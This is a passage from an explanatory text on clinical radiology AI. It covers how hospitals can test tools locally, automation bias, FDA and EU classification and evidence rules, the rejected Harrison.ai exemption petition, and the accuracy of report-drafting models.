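A hospital can find out how its own staff handle a particular product without waiting for that experiment. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask before trusting a tool. The first is what decision the tool changes, and another is what happens when the model is wrong and who bears the consequences. Published studies can answer these questions only in part, because the tool's errors and the clinicians' reactions can differ from place to place.

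A hospital should first test the tool on its own, using local cases with known outcomes and without showing its output to anyone who is treating patients. In the London study, only 0.9% of the images used to train Google's software came from Siemens machines, although Siemens makes about 16% of the machines in the British screening programme. On Siemens images, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with the software than with two human readers. That group included only 35 cancers, so the difference could be due to chance, but a hospital with Siemens machines would want to check. A run of 1,000 consecutive mammograms would give it a good estimate of the false alarms but would contain only about six cancers. To see what the tool misses, the hospital would also need a separate set of known cancers, including interval cancers.

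Next, the team can plant errors by having clinicians read a set of old cases in which the tool is sometimes wrong, either because the team picked cases where it fails or because someone altered its output. The set should include both false marks and missing marks, since people react to them so differently. Each clinician should read every case with and without the tool, and half of them should start with the tool, so that practice doesn't distort the comparison. Small tests give only rough estimates. If a radiologist catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. If she catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%.

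These tests can also show whether a remedy works locally. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch has suggested displaying the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. All three sound sensible, but so did the heat maps that failed to help clinicians with the biased pneumonia model. Before paying for a display of probabilities, a team could test the tool with and without it on errors the team has planted.

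Once the tool is in use, the hospital can track how often clinicians overrule it, but it needs separate rates for wrong and correct outputs, because a single overall rate could be very misleading. Among the women in London whose cancer was not found at that screen or who had none, arbitrators rejected about three quarters of the flags. That looks like healthy scepticism only when the women with cancer are grouped with those without. To separate the two groups, someone has to go back to the rejected flags after a year or more and check who developed cancer, and where.

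The tests need repeating because software updates and new scanners can change a tool's performance without anyone noticing. In an editorial on the eye-tracking experiment, the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends regularly evaluating the tool on a separate set of cases that represents each institution's patients (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). She worries that even experienced radiologists who have got used to a good tool might overlook a decline in its performance.

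Years of use could also weaken clinicians' ability to read scans without the tool. The experiments described above can't settle this, because each measured how people behave with a tool over only a few sessions. A hospital could check by having its radiologists read past cases without the tool before adoption and every year afterward, with a new set of cases each time. If their unaided sensitivity falls, they will also be worse at catching the cancers the tool misses, and the drop would be hard to see in daily results while the tool worked well.

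## How do regulators classify these tools, and what proof do they ask for?

A company usually needs a regulator's permission before a hospital can buy its tool. In the United States, the FDA judges a device against its intended use, which is the maker's formal statement of what the device does, which patients it is for and who will use it. The same network can therefore count as several devices. For example, a company could sell a network that detects bleeding on brain scans either to mark the bleeding or to move the scan up a radiologist's queue, and the FDA would want different proof for each use.

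US law sorts medical devices into three classes (FDA notice, Federal Register, 2025). Class I devices only have to follow general rules. Class II devices must also meet "special controls", requirements the FDA writes for one type of device, such as particular tests and labels. Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need full premarket approval. The radiology tools described here are all in class II. Their makers usually file a 510(k), an application showing that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If nothing comparable exists, the device starts in class III, and the maker can ask the FDA to create a new class II type for it.

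### Each kind of output has its own rules

The table summarises the rules for four types of radiology software, as they stand in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

| Type | What it may output | What the clinician still does | Usual proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (CADe, 892.2070) | Marks on parts of an image that may be abnormal | Reviews the images and makes the diagnosis | Readers do better with the tool; accuracy of the tool alone |
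| Diagnosis (CADx, 892.2060) | Information about a lesion that someone has already found, such as how suspicious it is | Makes the diagnosis and decides on care | Readers do better with the tool; accuracy of the tool alone |
| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x, 892.2090) | The presence, location and characteristics of a finding | Reviews the whole case, including the patient's history | Readers do better with the tool; accuracy of the tool alone, including whether it marks the right place |
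| Triage (CADt, 892.2080) | A notification that an urgent scan is waiting | Reads every scan, flagged or not | Flagged scans get a faster review; accuracy of the tool alone |

Triage software is not allowed to mark a location on the scan. According to the FDA's *Product Classification* database, it provides no results from its image analysis other than the triage or notification. Even if the network has located the bleeding, the radiologist learns only that the scan may be urgent and must find the reason herself. This makes a notification harder to check than a mark. The FDA limits the harm by requiring every scan to stay in the queue and normal care to remain the default.

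Review time for flagged scans, though, leaves out the patients whom the tool overlooks. Suppose 20 scans are waiting and the software flags four, but misses a small bleed on the scan in fifth place. If the four flagged scans were all behind it, that scan drops to ninth and the patient waits longer, even though the average review time for flagged scans improves.

None of the four types covers rule-out. Triage software may not remove cases from the queue, and the other three types leave the reading or the decisions to a clinician. A company that wanted to clear mammograms without a human reading them would need a different kind of authorisation. A safety net like the German one wouldn't qualify as triage software, because its alert marks the suspicious area.

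The FDA moved detection software for mammograms from class III to class II in January 2020. One commenter supported the change but wanted the FDA to require data from clinical use where necessary, to compare a device's performance before and after sale (Federal Register, 2020). The current special controls contain no such requirement. This looks like a real gap, because the failure of early mammography software to find more cancers only became clear after hospitals had used it for years.

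The FDA requires a different kind of proof for software that takes measurements. In February 2023 it created a class II device type for Caption Health's software, which estimates the ejection fraction from heart ultrasound. In June 2026 it added the rules for this type to the regulations through the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026). The maker must show that the software works as intended on objective measures of error, but doesn't have to show that cardiologists do better with it.

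The FDA suggests a Bland–Altman plot, among other measures. For each patient, researchers subtract a reference measurement from the software's measurement, then look at the spread of the differences. If the software's measurements are 2 points too low on average, and the standard deviation of the differences is 4 points, about 95% of the differences lie between −9.8 and +5.8 (−2 ± 1.96 × 4). The software could then measure a heart with a reference ejection fraction of 50% at anywhere from about 40% to 56%. This tests the tool directly, which is possible because a reference measurement exists. The plot doesn't show whether a cardiologist would notice when the software draws the heart chamber wrongly.

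### How a reader study works

For detection and diagnosis software, the FDA wants evidence that clinicians do better with the tool, because accurate software can still leave its users no more accurate. The usual evidence is a multi-reader multi-case study, in which a group of clinicians all read the same set of cases with and without the tool:

1. The company collects old cases whose outcome it knows. A random sample of 240 screening mammograms would contain only one or two cancers, so it adds more.
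2. Each clinician reads every case both ways and rates how suspicious it looks.
3. Statisticians calculate each clinician's AUC with and without the tool, and average the differences.
4. They test whether the average gain is larger than chance would explain, allowing for the fact that other readers or other cases would have given a different result.

Therapixel's MammoScreen is a typical example. It marks findings on mammograms, scores them from 1 to 10, and by default highlights those that score at least 5. According to Innolitics, which summarises FDA clearance files, 14 radiologists read 240 cases in the study for an early version, and the outcome of each case came from a biopsy or adequate follow-up rather than a panel of experts. The average AUC rose from 0.769 without the software to 0.798 with it (*p* = 0.035).

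The *p*-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.00 to 0.05, so the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate.

The number of readers matters as much as the number of cases. In simplified form, with *R* readers and *C* cases:

variance of the average gain ≈ *V*(readers)/*R* + *V*(cases)/*C* + *V*(rest)/(*R* × *C*)

*V*(readers) measures how much the tool's benefit varies between readers, *V*(cases) measures how much it varies between cases, and *V*(rest) measures all other variation. Suppose the benefit varies between readers with a standard deviation of 0.04. With three readers, this variation alone leaves a standard error of 0.023, however many cases they read, so a gain of 0.028 would be weak evidence of a benefit. With 14 readers, the standard error from this source falls to 0.011.

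In the same study, MammoScreen alone had an AUC of 0.79. Radiologists who used the software therefore did better than radiologists alone but hardly better than the software alone. This would be expected if they mostly moved towards the software's scores and caught few of its errors, though it could also have other explanations.

A reader study can't settle that question, because it measures only the final result and doesn't separate *d* from *r* in the earlier error formula. Suppose radiologists working alone are wrong in 20% of cases and a tool is wrong in 10%. If they copy every output, their error rate halves and the study succeeds, though they have caught none of the tool's mistakes. That may be good for patients while the tool stays as accurate as it was in the study, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a human check makes the tool safe.

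A newer version, which also reads three-dimensional mammograms, did better. Innolitics' *MammoScreen® (3)* reports a gain in AUC of 0.074 (95% confidence interval 0.047 to 0.101), with sensitivity up by 8.6 percentage points and specificity by 2.1. In the study for a competing product, Saige-Dx, radiologists' AUC rose from 0.865 without the software to 0.925 with it, according to Innolitics. These gains don't show which product is best, because radiologists without software scored 0.769 in the first MammoScreen study, so the cases or the readers must have been quite different from those in the Saige-Dx study.

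Updates don't always need a new study with radiologists. For a later version of Saige-Dx, the main goal of the standalone test was to show that the software was no less accurate than the previous version (Innolitics). This is much cheaper, and sensible for small changes. But two versions with the same overall accuracy can make different mistakes. If the new one puts fewer false marks on healthy breasts but misses more cancers, radiologists may do worse with it, since those in the British eye-tracking experiment did badly when the software failed to mark a cancer.

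### When decision-support software isn't a device

Some software that helps with diagnosis needs no FDA clearance at all. In 2016 Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, and in guidance from January 2026 the FDA (2026) explains how it interprets the exclusion. The software has to meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
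2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The FDA gives two examples that show how much depends on the software's input. In the first, software takes the findings a radiologist has recorded after examining an image and drafts a summary for the report. It adds a specific diagnostic recommendation based on guidelines, and a professional revises and finalises the draft. A single recommendation would normally fail the third criterion, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate. In the second example, the same software also analyses the image to produce the findings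 or make measurements. This makes it a device, and the FDA intends to enforce the rules.

A small, simple task therefore doesn't exempt a tool from regulation. Software that only measures a suspected lung nodule is a device because it analyses an image. Software that suggests possible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values can be excluded from regulation, even though diagnosis is a much higher-level task than measurement. Unregulated software may use the phrase "BI-RADS category 4" from a radiologist's report, because the phrase counts as medical information, but software that assigns category 4 from the mammogram is a device. QMR, which ranked diseases from findings that a physician typed in, might well qualify for this exclusion today.

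There is a reasonable argument for excluding image analysis. A physician who has entered the findings herself knows what the software started from and can judge whether the suggested diagnoses fit. Software that starts from an image can misread it before anyone has looked. But the exclusion covers all image analysis, including outputs that a radiologist could check in seconds. It would also apply to IAIA-BL, despite the model's short, readable sum, because the margin scores come from a mammogram.

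The fourth criterion is the closest the FDA comes to asking for interpretability. The agency recommends that makers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, and show patient-specific information, including what is missing or unexpected. It also warns against giving the user too much detail.

One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the report and the patient's record. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and published summary results. The decision isn't urgent, and the user has the training to assess the evidence. The FDA would still regulate it as a device, because the clinician can't tell which parts of the record the software uses, whether the validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

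A physician may be able to review the basis for a recommendation without being able to check whether it is right. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The score is fairly easy to understand because a physician can look at the inputs and the supporting studies. But she can't check the number for an individual patient, just as she can't check a five-year breast cancer risk.

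Time counts under the fourth criterion. If the same heart software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it becomes a device that the FDA intends to oversee, as does software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke. The FDA reasons that clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation, and that automation bias increases when they have to act quickly. It distinguishes between following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt came, which are similar to the errors linked to false and missing marks in the reader experiments.

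Software that fails the fourth criterion counts as a device, so its maker has to meet the device rules, which usually means proving that it works. The FDA thus lets some makers avoid its review if users can examine the basis of the software's advice, but opaque software can still reach the market with enough evidence that it works.

### The petition to skip some reviews

Harrison.ai filed its petition on 22 October 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The petition would have relaxed the device rules for all four types of software in the first table. A maker that already had clearance for a triage tool could have sold further triage tools without a new 510(k). A maker with clearance for any one of the other three types could have sold new tools of any of those three types without a new 510(k).

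The existing special controls would have stayed in force, so makers would still have had to run the tests, but they would not have had to submit the results for review before selling the product. In return, the petition proposed new safeguards requiring makers to monitor performance after sale, put the instructions for use inside the software, and sell only to sites that trained their staff on the device and whose main users could interpret the images without it.

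The law treats such a petition as granted if the FDA doesn't respond within 180 days, a deadline that would have fallen around 20 April 2026.

When deciding on exemptions, the FDA generally considers whether users can readily detect changes that affect a device's safety, by looking or by routine testing, before anyone is harmed. A device can also meet this criterion if the changes would not materially increase the risk of injury, a wrong diagnosis or ineffective treatment. Whether users can check a device is therefore a legal question. Harrison.ai argued that radiologists readily detect such changes when they look at the images. If that were true, it would be a good reason to review these tools less strictly.

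### What the radiologists' societies said

The RSNA opposed the petition outright. The society wrote that radiology AI can fail silently, through missed findings or late diagnoses instead of a visible breakdown (RSNA, 2026). It also doubted that one cleared product is evidence for a company's next one, because a company that succeeds with mammograms may have no experience of the patients, scanners and image artefacts that matter for a brain tumour tool. It argued that the petition would require physicians to trust the developer instead of the evidence.

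The American College of Radiology (2026) was less hostile. It took no firm position, but passed on its members' worries and listed ten recommendations in case the FDA granted the petition. One worry was that a company might get an easy product cleared just to unlock exemptions for harder ones. The college therefore wanted the earlier clearance to be for the same type of device and a similar kind of image. For instance, experience with detection on chest CT could count towards detection on abdominal CT, but a company that had only worked with flat chest X-rays should not get credit towards three-dimensional CT.

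Another worry was who would check the tools. Hospitals get no dedicated payment for testing and monitoring AI, and small practices often have to rely on the maker's assurances. A radiologist who disagrees with the software usually writes her own conclusion in the report and rarely stops to file a complaint, so the FDA's existing database of device problems would miss many errors that radiologists had noticed.

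The college also suggested that if only people qualified to read images on their own may use a tool, the FDA could consider testing the software by itself instead of testing whether readers improve with it. This change would have weakened the evidence. Harrison.ai has since taken up a similar proposal from the public comments. Reader studies are slow and expensive, and the company argues in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that clinicians routinely verify AI recommendations anyway.

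The experiments on automation bias are a strong objection to this. Even the most experienced of Dratsch's radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. A standalone test can show how often the software is wrong, but not how qualified people respond when it is. Harrison.ai has a stronger point when it says that reader studies often don't match clinical practice, since the early mammography software also looked better in an experiment than it did in hospitals. But that is a reason to collect better evidence from real use, and a standalone test is even further from real use than a reader study.

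### Why the FDA refused

The FDA rejected the petition on 1 April 2026 in a 16-page letter. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* gives the fullest account. The agency wrote that a 510(k) clearance shows that one device is substantially equivalent to another, not that its maker is good at developing such devices or that the same methods would suit its next product. The petition would also have let makers decide which safeguards were proportionate to a device's risk, with no way for the FDA to evaluate their plans.

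Two of the FDA's reasons are relevant to whether simpler outputs need less scrutiny. One is that detection and diagnosis need different tests. Harrison.ai had called the special controls for the two types "largely aligned, with all the same key elements", in a passage Carey quotes. This is a fair description of the written rules, which use much of the same wording for CADe and CADx. *From X-Rays to AI*, a handbook for regulatory professionals, also describes the requirements for their performance studies as comparable.

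The FDA's objection is about what the studies include. With CADx, the user picks out a suspicious finding and the software gives it a diagnostic score. Suppose a company tests such a tool on 200 masses that radiologists have outlined, half of them malignant, and the score separates the two groups well. If the company then wants to sell a detection tool, this test can't show how many cancers the new tool would miss, because radiologists had already found every mass in the test. It also can't show how many marks the tool would put on mammograms without a mass, because the test included none. A detection study needs whole images, many of them normal, and a rule for deciding whether a mark is close enough to the cancer to count.

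It seems right that the test depends on what a tool claims to do. Proof that a tool can find a mass isn't proof that it can tell whether the mass is malignant. A tool also doesn't get a lighter test just because its output is at a low semantic level.

The FDA's other reason is that radiologists can't always see a tool's errors. For an individual patient, nobody may know whether the radiologist and the software are right until a wrong output has led to a misdiagnosis. The agency gave the example of screening mammograms, where a physician often can't tell for certain without a biopsy whether the software was right to flag an area as suspicious.

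The FDA's view is too pessimistic for some marks. Radiologists in the Hungarian service dismissed 97% of the alerts they reviewed, and they recognised most of the false ones without a biopsy. But the FDA is right about the cases that matter most. In the London study, arbitrators rejected the software's flags about as often for women later diagnosed with cancer as for healthy women. Marks the software failed to make are even harder to check.

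The argument is stronger still for changes in a tool's performance, the subject of the exemption rule. A tool can get worse without its users noticing, even if its marks are perfectly visible. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, about 30 of them from women with cancer. If an update lowers the software's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the software will miss six of those cancers instead of three. To detect the change, she would have to notice three additional missing marks in a year, and she may overlook some of those cancers herself.

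Harrison.ai replied that the refusal left the central problem unsolved, because the FDA still asks for evidence that doesn't suit software covering many findings at once. The agency had pointed to another route, the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future updates and the tests each must pass, and can then release them without a new application. Harrison.ai welcomed the idea but said the plans, as the FDA now runs them, don't lower the evidence requirements. The RSNA, by contrast, would make the plans mandatory, with detailed version histories and a channel for hospitals to report problems directly to the FDA.

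The existing route is demanding but not closed. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through it in 2025, by Carey's count.

### Evidence, labels and explanations

None of the US rules for the four types requires a tool to explain its output for a particular patient. Makers must describe the algorithm to the FDA, including its major components and limitations. They must also tell users which patients and scanners the tool suits, how well it performed in important subgroups, and when it may fail. Makers of CADe/x software must also explain how to interpret its output. A concept bottleneck model and an end-to-end network with the same intended use would face the same basic requirements. These rules are close to what Ghassemi and colleagues recommend.

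In the United Kingdom, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which devices to use but doesn't license them. In January 2025 it conditionally recommended four AI tools that help urgent care clinicians spot fractures on X-rays, for use while the NHS collects more evidence. A health professional still looks at every X-ray, and the tools serve as a check against missed fractures. NICE allowed limited use early and asked for data from practice, which the American special controls for detection software don't require.

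The European Union pays more attention to how people use the output, and its Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could do. Under Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A tool with a simple output can therefore be in a high class if a wrong decision based on that output could cause serious harm.

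The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It also requires instructions covering accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. This goes further than the FDA's device rules, but it doesn't generally require that users understand how a network reached its answer, so a clear mark with good instructions could plausibly satisfy it.

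Article 14, on human oversight, requires a design that lets the people in charge understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. This comes closer to requiring that a clinician be able to check the output. But a radiologist who knows about automation bias can still follow a wrong suggestion, and a maker would learn more about that risk from a test with planted errors than from adding a warning to the manual.

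## Do models that draft the whole report make sub-tasks unnecessary?

The FDA sorts radiology software by its output, but some of the newest models can write almost anything a radiologist would. A drafting model takes an image, often with earlier images and the patient's history, and writes a report for the radiologist to edit and sign. Developers usually build it on a foundation model, a large network that they train on a wide range of data and then adapt to many tasks.

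Radiologists already use such drafts on a large scale. According to Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports*, the company's models had drafted reports for nearly 8 million examinations by 22 October 2026, all under a research protocol. If one model can cover everything in an image, a hospital may wonder why it should buy separate tools for bleeding, fractures and collapsed lungs.

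### What regulators have allowed so far

In the United States, three companies have an FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for software that drafts reports. The first went to a chest X-ray model from Cognita, Mosaic's AI lab, in March 2026, according to Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*. Aidoc received one in June for First Read, which also drafts chest X-ray reports and is meant to cover more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). The FDA refused a petition from Harrison.ai in April but granted the company a designation in November.

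According to Aidoc (2026), the designation is for technologies that meet an unmet need and could significantly advance the diagnosis of severe diseases. It gives the company priority with the agency and is supposed to speed up the review, but it isn't permission to sell the product. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company's announcement, describes the drafting software as investigational and not cleared, and adds that only 16% of devices with this status have received marketing authorisation. Some of the others are presumably still in development. Mosaic also calls its models investigational, and First Read appears not to have received clearance by the end of November.

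In November 2026 a2z Radiology AI announced EU certification for a2z-Drafter, a class IIb device that supports triage, detection and report drafting on CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis. It has no FDA clearance, and a2z Radiology AI and DeepHealth's *DeepHealth to Offer a2z Radiology AI's Report Drafting in Europe* lists only triage devices for the American market.

### A broad model behind a narrow output

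The FDA has cleared several tools that run on a broad model but have a narrow output. In September 2026 it cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a foundation model trained on large volumes of chest X-rays, but the clearance covers only detecting and locating four categories of finding: nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities in the centre of the chest, and abnormalities in the space around the lungs. In January, Aidoc (2026) had announced the clearance of another foundation model for triage of abdominal CT scans.

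| Software | Output | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Aidoc's abdominal CT triage | A notification for any of 14 conditions | FDA-cleared |
| DeepHealth's Chest XRay | Marks for four categories of finding | FDA-cleared |
| a2z-Drafter | A list drawn from 182 findings, which reporting software can turn into a draft | Certified in the EU, not cleared in the US |
| First Read | Draft text for a chest X-ray report | FDA Breakthrough designation |

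So a model that isn't divided into sub-tasks can still give a separate output for each one. A radiologist checks a mark from Chest XRay the same way she would check one from a network trained only to find nodules, and the FDA can test these marks the same way too.

Even a2z-Drafter keeps much of the split into sub-tasks. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-founder, stresses that the company evaluated each finding separately against preset criteria, which is more informative than one average score for the quality of the text. But separate tests don't show how false alarms add up when a radiologist gets all the results together. If each of the 182 findings had a specificity of 99% and errors were independent, 84% of patients with none of the findings would get at least one false finding. At a specificity of 99.9%, 17% would.

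### What the radiologist has to check

A phrase like "small right pleural effusion" means that there is fluid around the lung, that it is on the right, and that there isn't much of it. The radiologist can check each claim against the image. But if the draft leaves out a nodule, she has no claim to check, just as with a missing mark.

The best evidence on these two kinds of error comes from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, tested a model called MAIRA-X on 600 chest X-ray studies. Nine radiologists, three per study, reviewed the original and model-written reports without knowing which were which. They counted an omission when a whole sentence was missing, and a sentence error when changing an existing sentence would fix the problem.

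| | Radiologists' original reports | MAIRA-X |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences acceptable as written | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Reports with at least one sentence error | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| Reports with at least one omission | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| Reports with at least one critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Reports needing no change | 84.5% | 79.4% |

The model's sentences are almost as good as the radiologists'. The model does worse mainly because of what it leaves out, which a score for the acceptability of sentences can't measure. A hospital that evaluated drafts by counting how many sentences its radiologists edit would also miss these omissions.

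The radiologists in this study judged reports, so it doesn't show how many omissions would remain after a radiologist edited and signed a draft. By a rough calculation, 127 of 1,000 drafts would have an omission, compared with 80 of 1,000 original reports, so a radiologist would have to fix 37% of the incomplete drafts to match the original reports. In the British eye-tracking experiment, readers caught 39% of the cancers that the software had failed to mark. If a radiologist caught omissions at that rate, 77 reports would still have one, almost the same as the originals. At 71%, the readers' rate without the software, 37 would. Neither rate is a prediction, because finding cancers on difficult mammograms is different from noticing missing sentences in chest X-ray reports.

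MAIRA-X may also do worse outside the Mayo Clinic. Sharma and colleagues trained it on 3.1 million Mayo studies and ran the comparison on Mayo patients. An earlier model in the same family, trained on public data from several institutions, did much worse on Mayo's images.

A fixed template can turn some omissions into statements that a radiologist can check. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) gives an example of a report that comments on every region in turn, including the normal ones: airways open, left lung clear, bones normal. If there is a broken rib, "bones normal" is wrong, and the radiologist knows where to look. This works only if she checks the normal statements, which are the easiest to skim.

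*For the record*, a review of software that turns recorded consultations into clinical notes, reports that clinicians who check the drafts have the same difficulty with omissions. It also cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a doctor who checks a consultation note was present for the conversation and may remember that the patient mentioned chest pain. A radiologist has a similar advantage only if she looks at the image before reading the draft.

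### How much time does a draft save?

Drafts make reporting much faster. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, a prospective study of chest X-rays, the median time per report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. For normal X-rays it fell to 12 seconds.

Twelve seconds may be long enough for a proper search. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, includes a study in which radiologists took an average of about 13 seconds to read a normal chest X-ray without AI. The two studies may have measured different things, but much of the time saved could come from less typing and dictating, and the radiologists could be looking at the image for nearly as long as before.

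If so, hospitals could have radiologists read the image before opening the draft and still keep most of the saving. The draft would then serve more as a second check, because its omissions wouldn't erase findings the radiologist had already seen. Reading the image first wouldn't protect completely against errors in the draft. Radiologists in the Milan experiment often gave up a correct first impression when the software contradicted it, and a draft that includes "no pleural effusion" could have the same effect.

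The studies of quality are fairly encouraging. The same review describes an experiment in which drafts cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and raised sensitivity for several findings, including from 84.3% to 90.8% for a widened shadow in the centre of the chest. The corresponding author worked for the developer. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists reported on each patient separately, one with a draft and one without. The reports written with drafts scored 4.36 for quality, compared with 4.12 for those written without. A senior radiologist then revised the reports before anyone used them, a check that a hospital short of radiologists might not have.

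*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* covers drafts in clinical use. Radiologists were more efficient at documenting the 11,980 studies they interpreted with the model, and peers reviewed 800 studies to assess quality.

Radiologists also disagree with each other's reports, so "error" is harder to define than it appears from these percentages. In one large study summarised in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and only 73.3% of radiologists' reports. They found omitted or missed findings in 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the radiologists' reports.

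A hospital most needs to know how many of a draft's errors stay in the signed report. Average quality scores can't measure this, because better wording in many reports can outweigh a missed tumour in one. The planted-error test would work here too. A team could delete a true finding from some drafts, insert a false one in others, and count how many of each its radiologists correct.

### Are the written steps the real steps?

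Some models write out their reasoning before the report, which seems to give the radiologist more to check. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* also used a second language model to rewrite the reasoning into structured reports. If the reasoning and the report agree, that may only mean the second model rewrote the reasoning consistently, and both could still be wrong about the image.

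She also can't assume that the written reasoning produced the conclusion. In the experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, removing the material behind a stated step rarely changed the answer, though other experiments have found a stronger link between the stated reasoning and the answer. She is better off treating each step as a claim about the image that she can check. For example, "The left lung base is hazy" is useful if she can see the haze, whether or not the model relied on it.

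The same applies to language models that work through a whole case by asking questions and ordering tests one after another, as DxDirector is meant to. A physician can review each request before anyone carries it out and refuse an unnecessary scan, which is an advantage over getting the diagnosis all at once.

A test the model never requests is much harder to notice. Suppose a patient has chest pain, and the model requests a heart tracing, a blood test for heart damage and a chest X-ray. All three are normal, and it diagnoses acid reflux. Each request was sensible, but the model didn't check for a recent long flight, which might have suggested a blood clot in the lung. The physician has to think of the clot herself. The evaluation in which reviewers found 94.5% of a system's test decisions reasonable has the same weakness, because a sequence of reasonable tests can still lack the one that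 mattered.

### Putting the stages back

Some developers have gone back to stages while keeping a single model. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *A unified multi-task framework enables interpretable chest radiograph analysis*, describe IMT-CXR, which reads a chest X-ray in three stages:

1. It recognises which diseases are present.
2. It characterises them by location, size and severity, and outlines structures such as the heart and lungs.
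3. It writes the report, using the results of the first two stages as a prompt.

The second stage includes measurements that a radiologist can repeat. To judge whether a heart is enlarged, the model outlines the heart and the chest and divides the heart's width by the chest's. A heart 16 cm wide in a chest 28 cm wide has a ratio of 0.57, which is the average for moderately enlarged hearts in the study's data. The model's average ratios for mild, moderate and severe enlargement were each within 0.01 of the true averages, although errors for individual patients could be larger.

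Xu and colleagues also tested whether the report depends on the earlier stages. When they deliberately gave the model a wrong severity or location, the descriptions in the report became less accurate, and when they gave it the true attributes, the report improved. This is better evidence than most written reasoning comes with, but the test is still modest, because a model that copies "large" from its prompt into the report would pass it. The last stage also receives the image, so the report can be based on information that the earlier stages never listed, unlike the diagnosis in a strict concept bottleneck model.

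A radiologist could in principle correct a stage and have the model rewrite the report, but she would have a lot to correct. The model got the severity of fluid around the lung right in 61.8% of cases and the severity of a collapsed lung in 57.8%. Its accuracy in locating disease ranged from 42.5% to 56.3% on three image collections it had no extra training on. Visible stages make such errors easier to find, but a radiologist who checked every stage might save little time.

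In a blinded review of 160 cases from four centres, three radiologists rated 66% of the model's reports as at least as good as the originals. The omission rate was 1.87% for the model's reports and 1.25% for the originals, and the rate of other errors was 2.24% for the model's reports and 2.00% for the originals. As with MAIRA-X, the gap was wider for omissions, though with so few cases it could be due to chance. The study's rates are far lower than those of Sharma and colleagues, presumably because the two teams counted differently, so the difference doesn't show that IMT-CXR is the better model.

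If the first stage misses a disease, the later stages can't do much about it, since the second has nothing to characterise and the third has no prompt to mention it. Xu and colleagues attribute the rare severe errors, including missed cases of collapsed lung, mainly to the first stage. *CogRad* (2026) adds a fourth stage that checks the finished report against the image and can send it back if a statement has weak support. This should help with false statements but not with omissions, because the system depends on its first analysis of the whole image to avoid those.

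### One broad model or many narrow ones?

The main argument for broad models is coverage, since a narrow tool leaves the rest of the scan unchecked. In Harrison.ai's internal tests on 14 important findings, the draft reports included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed.

Mosaic makes a similar claim from 237,905 examinations that radiologists had read without AI. Panels of radiologists reviewed a random subset of those in which the models' draft, the original report or both contained a finding, without being told which report it came from. Mosaic reports that the models increased detection by about 40% on average, and by 57.5% for lung nodules or masses on chest X-rays. These percentages are apparently relative to the original radiologists' findings, so for every 100 nodules or masses they reported, the models would have added 57 or 58. The percentages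 don't show how many of the 100 the models missed, or how many of the extra findings a radiologist would have accepted. The arbitrators in London, for example, rejected most of the software's flags on cancers that surfaced later.

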